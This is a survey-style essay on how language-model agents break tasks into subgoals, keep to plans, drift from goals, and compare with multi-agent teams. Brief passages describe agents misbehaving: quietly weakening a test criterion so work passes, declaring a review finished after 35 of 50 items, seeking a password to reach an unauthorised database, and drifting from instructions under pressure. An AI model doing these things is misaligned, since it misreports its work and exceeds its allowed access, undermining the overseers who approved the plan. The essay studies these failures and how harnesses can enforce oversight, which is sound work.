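Such changes are often right. Suppose an agent's list for the login bug is to reproduce the fault, correct the code and confirm that all tests pass. If the fault turns out to be in an outside library, the agent should replace the second item with an upgrade of that library. But if one test keeps failing, the agent could also weaken the last item to "confirm that the main tests pass". Both edits look like normal responses to new information. An HTN planner without a suitable method would have reported failure in both cases.

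When an agent revises the lemmas in a formal proof, Lean or Rocq can check that they still imply the original theorem. For other work, the nearest substitute is a test of the parent task that the agent can't edit. The agent can then rearrange the subtasks without changing the goal they serve.

*ProLoop* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to single subgoals. A language model writes a subgoal, such as heating a mug, and another call turns it into explicit conditions. After every action, a small classifier compares these conditions with the observed state. If the evidence supports all of them, the agent moves on. If the evidence contradicts one, or the action was invalid, the agent receives a prompt to correct its actions but keeps the same subgoal. In tests on ALFWorld, the household simulation, this improved success by about 13% and reduced interactions by about a third.

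This design stops the executor from lowering its standard halfway through a subgoal. But a language model still writes the conditions, and the classifier will enforce them even if they are inadequate.

### Keeping the tree in view

Unlike a BDI agent, which stores its intentions in a data structure, a language model has to find its plan among everything else in its context window. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) found in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, got stuck partway through nearly half its runs on a set of web tasks. Planning with explicit subgoals during the run raised the success rate of Gemini models by about ten percentage points.

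Many coding agents keep a to-do list that the model rewrites through a tool call, which puts the latest version near the end of the context. The harness can instead repeat the original plan at intervals. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) reinserted the plan every five steps while a programming agent worked, and the success rate improved with all four models they tested. The repeated plan doesn't reflect what the agent has learned since it was written, while an edited list keeps any mistakes the agent made in editing it, such as wrongly dropping or weakening a subtask.

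Folding shortens the context by replacing the history of a finished subgoal with a brief record. The agent keeps the full history only for the subgoal it is working on. The agent must therefore judge correctly when a subgoal is finished, and two recent systems train models to do this.

### Training a model to keep or switch a subgoal

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) has the model write three things at every turn: the word KEEP or SWITCH, the current subgoal, and an action. If it writes KEEP, it copies the previous subgoal. The model makes up the subgoals as it goes. Nobody labels them as good or bad, and the only reward comes from the environment.

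The difficulty is to work out which decisions deserve the credit for a success. HiPER treats each stretch between two switches as one large step when it assesses the choice of subgoal, and assesses the individual actions within that stretch. For the switching decision, a second network estimates the expected reward from choosing a new subgoal in state *s*, written *V*ʰⁱᵍʰ(*s*), and from continuing with the old subgoal *o*, written *V*ˡᵒʷ(*s*, *o*). The training signal is

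(*q* − β) × (*V*ʰⁱᵍʰ(*s*) − *V*ˡᵒʷ(*s*, *o*)),

where *q* is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it didn't, and β is the probability it gave to switching. Suppose a new subgoal would lead to success 80% of the time and the old one 50%, and the model gave switching a probability of 20%. If it switched, the signal is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so training makes switching more likely in that situation. If it kept the old subgoal, the signal is −0.2 × 0.3 = −0.06, which makes keeping it less likely.

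Early in training, the model switched subgoals more and more often, but it then settled into keeping each one for several steps. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, and GiGPO is a newer one that gives credit for individual steps.

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 19.5% |
| PPO | 82.8% | 68.7% |
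| GiGPO | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 97.4% | 83.3% |

On ALFWorld, HiPER's largest gain over GiGPO was on tasks that involve putting away two objects, where success rose from 79.2% to 95.5%.

*HIPIF*, which Diao, Lu and colleagues published in June 2026, adds folding, which reduces the record of a finished subgoal to its description and the last observation. After each action, the model generates an explanation of whether the current subgoal is complete, then a reflection on either the next subgoal or the next action. Training also penalises clear mistakes, such as a subgoal that includes an object absent from the scene or an action repeated with the same result.

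One test task was to put two rolls of toilet paper in a toilet. A version without subgoals lost track of its progress and returned to the first roll after placing it. A version without reflection tried to place the second roll before finding it. The full system kept searching until it found the second roll.

With the 7B model, HIPIF succeeded on 99.2% of ALFWorld tasks. Success fell to 93.8% without reflection, 91.4% without the penalties, and 87.5% without subgoals and folding. An average run used 16,600 input tokens, compared with 37,800 without subgoals and folding, because it finished in 16.5 steps instead of 38. Both versions used about 1,000 input tokens per step.

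The two systems are hard to rank. Diao and colleagues report 96.1% for HIPIF with a 3B model and 88.3% for their own run of HiPER with the same model. But Peng and colleagues had reported 95.3% for HiPER with a 1.5B model, so the result must depend heavily on the training setup or the version of the test. These ALFWorld scores are also too high to leave much room for improvement. On VirtualHome, another household simulation, HIPIF with the 7B model reached only 68.8%.

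Folding also makes it harder to correct a wrong judgement that a subgoal is complete, because it removes most of the evidence. It can discard useful information too, such as the location of a second object seen while searching for the first. ProLoop tries to prevent this loss by having the planner note, before each subgoal begins, what information later subgoals may need.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its original objective. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts. For example, if a summary of the delivery mentions only the flight, the agent may stop once the package reaches airport 2. Repeating the goal would help. In binding drift, the goal is still in the context, but the agent connects it with the wrong object. If the summary says "take the package to the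 office" and there are now two packages, the agent may take the wrong one, so the summary has to identify which package is meant.

In 2025, Arike and colleagues found that agents could drift over long contexts when researchers pressured them to abandon their instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent models in a stock-trading simulation, with instructions to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. These models mostly kept to the goal under pressure. But when they took over a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued the drift. This is a risk for systems that start a task with a cheap model and pass its history to a stronger one.

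The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes inaction as the more frequent kind of drift. In its example, an agent told to return to a carbon-neutral goal neglects to sell the polluting stocks it already holds. A reviewer who checks each action for violations could miss this, and would have to compare the portfolio with the goal to find it.

These experiments apply pressure or plant a bad history on purpose, so they don't measure how often agents drift in ordinary work.

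### Whether the written plan governs behaviour

An agent can also keep its goal but ignore its plan. Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs in which a programming agent tried to fix real software faults. The agent normally has a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, write a patch and validate it. The researchers removed the plan, repeated it during the run, or omitted, added or reordered phases. The four models tested, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, are now old.

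They scored compliance as

(*coverage* × *order* × *fidelity*)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run, and order is the share that appear in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds other kinds of step. An agent that reads the code, patches it and submits covers two of the four planned phases. It scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall.

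Without a plan, the models defaulted to patterns learned in training. Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, still went through all four phases in most runs, while the two DeepSeek models mostly just read and patched. All four models fixed fewer faults without the plan, and the drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1, although it had followed the plan least closely. A plan can therefore influence an agent that doesn't follow it exactly.

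When the plan put the patch before reproduction, DeepSeek-V3 often followed that order, but Devstral-small still reproduced the fault first. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced faults more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only the reproduction phase.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan is worse than none. Part of their evidence is weak, because it comes from 349 runs in which DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed tool calls when its plan lacked the reproduction phase. Those runs show that the model was sensitive to its prompt, but are little evidence about the quality of the plan.

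Agents are less likely to follow longer plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Qwen3.6 kept to its declared order in 66% of runs with the shortest plans and 5% of runs with plans of more than ten steps on WebArena, a set of web tasks. Some of this decline is inevitable, since a longer plan gives the agent more chances to deviate. Enforcing the chosen structure with programs raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on software repair. Better adherence may not explain all of the ALFWorld gain, because the best structure there involves trying several plans and keeping the most promising run.

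In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for the influence of a written task list inside a model. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four programming subtasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They searched its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. They could usually identify the next subtask from the output of 122 heads before the model began writing code for it.

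In a further experiment with a broader set of 250 heads, they waited until the model was partway through its work, then replaced what these heads read from the task list with stored values from a different list. The rest of the model still read the real list. In about 94% of cases, the model then implemented the next subtask from the other list.

The researchers suggest that the model keeps rereading the task, compares it with the work so far and selects what remains, rather than carrying its goal forward from word to word. Their evidence that it makes this comparison is weaker. When they changed what the heads searched for, to make a finished subtask appear in the model's record of progress, the model moved on to the predicted subtask only 57% of the time, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads.

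If this account holds for agents in long runs, it would help explain why reminders work and why leaving the goal out of a summary is so harmful. But the experiment used short programs and one main model. The researchers also found that models of this size don't reliably keep a subgoal, as a BDI agent should, when they meet an unexpected obstacle.

The model followed the task list here much more closely than the models tested by Liu and colleagues followed the repair plan. One likely reason is that the list specified what to produce, while the repair plan specified how to work, and the models had already learned their own ways of working.

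### What approving a plan covers

People who can see a plan can object before it is carried out. Behnke, Höller and colleagues (2016) point out in *Change the Plan* that a planner can produce a solution its user doesn't like, and that users may not know their preferences in advance. For example, someone might learn only from seeing a delivery plan that the package will spend a night at the airport. A planner should therefore let users change a plan as well as approve or reject it.

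People can also approve bad plans. In a 2025 study by Gaole He and colleagues, 248 participants worked with a language-model agent on everyday tasks of varying risk, such as booking flights. The agent planned and then acted in a simulation. This worked well when the plan was good and people stayed involved during execution, but participants easily misjudged how far to trust a plan that looked plausible.

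A person's approval of the initial plan also loses value with each revision. To limit this, the harness could apply the idea of plan stability by showing the person only the differences from the approved version and requesting fresh approval when a change affects the goal or the test for completion. This works only if the agent follows the displayed plan.

When the plan in the repair experiments left out reproduction, only about half of the kinds of step in Devstral-small's runs belonged to the three remaining phases. Most of the added steps were probably harmless, since this model often ran existing tests without being told to. But Liu and colleagues also mention that an agent might open a pull request after validating its patch, even though the plan doesn't include one. That would show the work to other people, which someone who approved only a repair may not have wanted.

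An HTN plan lists every action, so an executor can refuse anything that isn't on the list. A language-model agent may instead have a task like "Fix the login bug", which doesn't specify which actions are allowed. If the agent lacks access to a database, it might add the subtask of finding a password, which would serve the approved goal. The harness therefore has to enforce permissions separately from the plan, by withholding tools or requiring approval for particular actions.

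## Whether explicit decomposition still helps as models improve

Someone who builds a task tree around a language model assumes four things:

- The task exceeds what one run of the model can handle.
- The parts are easier than the whole.
- Splitting the task and joining the results cost less than the easier parts save.
- The model doesn't already divide the task in the same way in its own reasoning.

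If any of these is false, the tree may only waste tokens. Better models make some of them less likely to hold, but the tree can still help. Suppose a model completes a task in a single run 50% of the time. If the task is split into five parts, it completes each part 95% of the time. It divides the task sensibly 90% of the time and joins the results correctly 90% of the time. The tree then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95⁵ × 0.9, or about 63%, compared with 50% for the single run.

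A later model completes the whole task 80% of the time and each part 99%. If it is no better at dividing and joining, the tree succeeds 77% of the time, which is worse than the single run. If it now does each of those steps correctly 97% of the time, the tree succeeds 89% of the time and is again the better choice. Whether decomposition still helps therefore depends largely on whether models improve at dividing and joining work as fast as they improve at doing it. People also give better models larger tasks, which lowers the success rate of the single run again.

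The task largely determines whether it is too big for one run and whether its parts are easier. An input of four million tokens doesn't fit in a context window of one million, and a part of a crafting task is usually a smaller crafting task. The dispute is mostly about the overhead of splitting and what the model already does by itself.

### The case for a single run

Current models can reason at length before acting. Without a harness to direct it, a model can list subgoals, work on one, drop it if it proves mistaken, and choose another. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more classical planning problems this way than the best symbolic planner in the same test. An external task tree may therefore duplicate subgoals the model would have chosen anyway and make them harder to change.

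Decomposition also loses information. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued this in the June 2025 essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents". A multi-agent system here means several model runs with separate contexts working on one task. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes the essay's two principles. The first is that agents should share full records of their work, not just messages. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

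In an interview, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan compares delegation to a game of telephone and gives the example of building a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One agent might build the background and another the bird in styles that don't match, even though neither made an error in its own subtask. A more careful task description would help only if its writer knew in advance that style would matter, and a programming job involves very many choices that could cause the same problem.

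An HTN planner doesn't have this problem, because the state contains everything one task can pass to the next. Simon's nearly decomposable systems likewise allowed separate work only because each part needed just a short summary of the others. Yan claims, in effect, that programming work often has no such summary.

One agent can do in sequence whatever a team does in parallel, and it has more information while doing so. A team can therefore do better only if the single agent's context gets too full, if time matters, or if the agent uses its freedom poorly. The first limit matters less as models handle long contexts better. But the recursive systems described earlier did much better than a single run even on inputs that fitted easily in the context window, so a large enough window does not ensure that a single agent does the work well.

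### Teams and single agents on similar budgets

A team of agents may outperform a single agent only because it used more tokens. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to control for this. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same tools and prompts throughout. They gave each agent in a team fewer rounds of reasoning and the single agent proportionally more, to keep total token use comparable.

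They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In a centralized team, an orchestrator divides the work among other agents, checks their results and combines them, which makes it the closest of the four to a task tree. Independent agents work separately, and the harness just puts their answers together. Decentralized agents debate with each other, and hybrid teams have both an orchestrator and some direct discussion. The table gives average success rates, rounded to whole percentages:

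| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 63 | 62 | 56 |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Minecraft crafting (PlanCraft) | 57 | 28 | 17 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34 | 28 | 35 |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations. A single agent did these one after another and explored each too little. The centralized team scored 28 percentage points higher than the single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. But independent agents, which had no orchestrator to divide the work, gained 20 of those 28 points. Most of the gain may therefore come from looking at the question several times, and the rest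 from dividing and checking the work.

In the crafting tasks, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything to do.

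On TextCraft, another game of crafting Minecraft items, ADaPT and trained recursive agents gained a great deal from decomposition. These results probably differ from PlanCraft's because the work was split differently. The TextCraft systems delegated making ingredients, each a complete smaller task, whereas the team in the example delegated stages of a three-step job. So the PlanCraft result is good evidence against dividing a short sequence among several agents, but it doesn't show that crafting can't be decomposed.

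Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between finance and crafting to sequential dependence. However, their benchmark complexity score, which is meant to reflect such dependence, is nearly the same for the two, at 0.41 for finance and 0.42 for crafting. They base the explanation mainly on the records of individual runs. It is plausible, but testing it would require varying the dependence within one kind of task.

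It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every arrangement. They also report that single agents achieved three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralized teams, although both succeeded about 46% of the time overall. These results can't both be based on the same token counts. The teams may have used extra tokens for messages that the matched budget left out. If so, the extra tokens account for part of the teams' gain on financial tasks, and the teams did worse on crafting tasks despite using more tokens.

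### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues estimate from a statistical model of all 260 configurations that adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. If this threshold were reliable, it would strongly support the opposing view, because better models would cross it on more and more kinds of task.

The evidence for the 45% threshold is mixed. In a separate check on the software and command-line benchmarks, it predicted correctly for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though with only 20 tasks in each. But the threshold comes from dividing one estimated coefficient by another, and the first could easily be zero. The term behind it was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for similarities between results on the same benchmark. The effect that held up best in this test was that scores are higher where single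 agents already do well.

The financial results contain a counterexample. OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% as single agents, just above the threshold, and centralized teams raised this to 79%. A high single-agent score leaves less room for improvement, but whether the task has separable parts seems to matter more.

The number of agents matters too. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralized team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim and colleagues estimate that, under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) instead lets the total number of tokens grow with the team. On web development tasks, the number of tokens per agent was lowest at about eight agents and then rose, while the total increased throughout. Token counts don't measure the quality of the websites,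 however.

Kim and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Anthropic and Cognition

In the same month as Yan's essay, Anthropic published *How we built our multi agent research system*, which seemed to recommend the opposite. In Anthropic's research tool, a lead agent divides a question among subagents, which search in parallel and report back. Anthropic reported that a team of Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team found them, while the single agent failed to find them with slow, sequential searches.

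The test did not hold the token budget fixed. Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* reports that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The result therefore shows that delegation is one way to use a large budget, but not whether a single agent, perhaps with regular summaries, could have used the same budget equally well.

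The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic found its design less suitable for interdependent work such as programming, which was Yan's subject. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* reconciles them by distinguishing reading from writing. Ten agents can read ten companies' websites independently, and if two of them interpret a source differently, the lead agent can compare their reports. But agents writing parts of one program make conflicting decisions that someone has to merge afterwards. In Anthropic's system, the subagents mostly read, and the final synthesis is not divided among them.

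Both companies have since changed their positions. In 2025, Yan expected agents to learn to work together as single agents improved. In April 2026, he wrote for Cognition that "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute ideas but only one thread of work makes changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists the forms this takes at Cognition. One agent reviews another's code, a small, fast model consults a larger one when needed, and a manager delegates to other agents, though this delegation still causes some trouble.

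Cognition's products go somewhat beyond that rule by letting several agents write at once. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) describes a main agent that divides a large job among full copies of Devin, resolves conflicts and compiles the results. Each copy works on its own virtual machine, where it can change and test code. The separate machines stop the copies from overwriting each other's files, but the main agent still has to detect any incompatible decisions they make.

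Anthropic, meanwhile, became more cautious about using multiple agents for ordinary work. Its *Building multi-agent systems*, written when Claude Opus 4.5 was current, advises developers to start with one agent and reports that some teams spent months on elaborate systems, then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent versions typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks. When one experiment divided software development among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

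As a remedy, it proposes splitting tasks by context rather than by type of work. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for the code's design. Research on Asian and European markets can go to different agents, as can two components with a well-defined interface. This fits the PlanCraft example, where the team had divided one small job by type of work.

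For very large jobs, though, Anthropic now offers more delegation than before. Its *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, from May 2026, describes runs with tens to hundreds of parallel subagents for jobs such as a migration affecting hundreds of files. Anthropic both recommends these runs and charges for the tokens they use, and it has published no comparison with a single agent on an equal budget. But the two companies' practices have become quite similar, since both use one agent for most programming work and many for jobs that divide into separable pieces.

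### What a stronger model made unnecessary

A direct test of the opposing view would remove an agent's planning component and repeat this with weaker and stronger models. There seem to be no controlled studies of this kind with current models. The closest thing to one is a March 2026 report by Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, about a harness that builds complete web applications.

The first version used Claude Opus 4.5 and had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then built one feature at a time, in sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and an evaluator agreed on what would count as finished. Afterwards, the evaluator clicked through the running application and reported faults. The planner left out technical details on purpose, because a wrong detail at that stage would have affected everything built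 on it.

Rajasekaran asked both the harness and a single agent for a program to make retro video games. The harness's planner wrote a specification with 16 features in ten sprints. The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent, but its game could be played. In the single agent's version, the characters appeared but didn't respond to the controls. The two runs differed in planning, sprints, evaluation and budget, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped.

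Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness, eventually by removing one component at a time to see which ones mattered. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and the simplified harness used the new model:

| Component | With Opus 4.5 | With Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Used | Kept, because the generator attempted too little without it |
| Sprints | Needed for coherent work | Removed |
| Evaluator | After every sprint | At the end, and useful only for work near the model's limit |

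Without sprints, the new model worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. Rajasekaran had already dropped an earlier component, which regularly restarted the work with a fresh agent and a written handover. An older harness had used these restarts because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it expected to run out of context, but Opus 4.5 mostly didn't.

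These observations support the opposing view on one point. The work was divided into features because the model lost track, and a model that didn't lose track could do without that division. The planner was kept because it decided how much to build. The assumptions behind a tree can therefore fail at different times. But this evidence is one engineer's judgement of a few applications, and the old and new harnesses built different programs.

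Older results point in the same direction. ADaPT's largest gain came with a weak executor. With GPT-5.6 Luna and the same preselected tools, TaReD's recursion completed no more tasks than a plain ReAct agent. But removing a four-phase plan from a repair agent hurt performance with all four models tested, and explicit subgoals still helped Gemini models on web tasks. In those web tests, Wang and colleagues found that the much smaller Gemma-12B, after training on human demonstrations, got stuck less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though still in over 30% of its runs. A generally stronger model may not be better at keeping a long task on course without training for that.

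Developers can also use decomposition in training instead of in the harness. Wang and colleagues used subgoals as intermediate rewards to train an open model, Gemma3-12B, and its success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. The best earlier open system, WebRL, had reached 38.4%, so training itself, rather than the subgoals, probably accounts for most of the increase. The rest suggests that an explicit list of subgoals can help during training even if the finished agent runs without one.

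A strong model's high score inside an elaborate harness also doesn't show that the model needs the harness. Lumer and colleagues report that their recursive system scored 89.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81.4% with GPT-5, and suggest that recursion and model quality reinforce each other. They give no result for Sonnet 4.5 without the recursion, so we can't tell whether recursion's advantage over a single agent grew or shrank with the change of model.

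### Who writes the tree and who enforces it

Arguments about decomposition often combine three claims: a person should write the decomposition, the harness should enforce one, and the model should be free to create one. Designers can build a system on any one of these claims without adopting the others.

| Arrangement | Who divides the task | What enforces the division |
|---|---|---|
| Million-move Tower of Hanoi | People | The harness |
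| Centralized teams tested by Kim and colleagues | An orchestrating model | The harness, which always uses a team |
| Dynamic workflows in Claude Code | The model, in a script | The program that runs the script |
| Ordinary subagents | The model | Nothing, since the model may do the work itself |

**A person should write the decomposition.** The Tower of Hanoi experiment supports this for tasks that someone already knows how to divide well. So do the long reasoning problems on which human advice about decomposition improved a recursive system's score. Neither result shows that a person would do better than a model on an unfamiliar task. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) points out that workflows people write in advance tend to be generic because they have to cover every case, while a model can write one for the job at hand.

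The comparisons between teams and single agents don't test this claim, because a model divided the work in the centralized teams. Rajasekaran's report also provides little evidence about it, because people had decided that there would be sprints, but the planner wrote the list of features.

The losses on PlanCraft are the clearest evidence against having the harness enforce decomposition everywhere. The agents had to work as a team even when the job had only three steps, and a model given the choice might have done it alone. The sprints are a milder case of a rule that stayed in place after it was no longer needed.

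Enforcement helps more when the model tends to stop too soon. Anthropic gives the example of a security review in which Claude deals with 35 of 50 items and declares the job finished, whereas a program that loops over the items goes through all 50. Requiring subagents also made complete document reviews more common, and enforcing a plan structure with programs nearly doubled success in the simulated household. A better model may make such enforcement unnecessary, but the model's own report that it has finished is not enough to show that the harness can drop it.

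**The model should be free to delegate.** This claim is the easiest to reconcile with the opposing view, because a model that can plan within one run can choose not to delegate. It still has to judge when delegating would help. Lumer and colleagues report failures in which their system's main agent treated a long counting task as a simple lookup and answered directly. An untrained small model gained little from the option to use subagents. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, a model trained to delegate did much better than a trained single agent, even on crafting tasks that fit in the context window.

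That is the best evidence that an explicit tree can add more than extra room, though it comes from a small model on artificial tasks. The evidence for letting the strongest models delegate freely is mostly products and examples, such as the use of dynamic workflows to translate the Bun software from one programming language to another.

Dynamic workflows also offer a new way to let a model choose a decomposition and then enforce it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude writes a script that determines which subagents run and in what order, and another program executes it. Users can read, save and share these scripts, which then start to resemble an HTN method library written by a model. For more flexibility, Anthropic suggests telling Claude to treat a saved workflow as a template rather than run it word for word, so a later model can still depart from an earlier one's decomposition.
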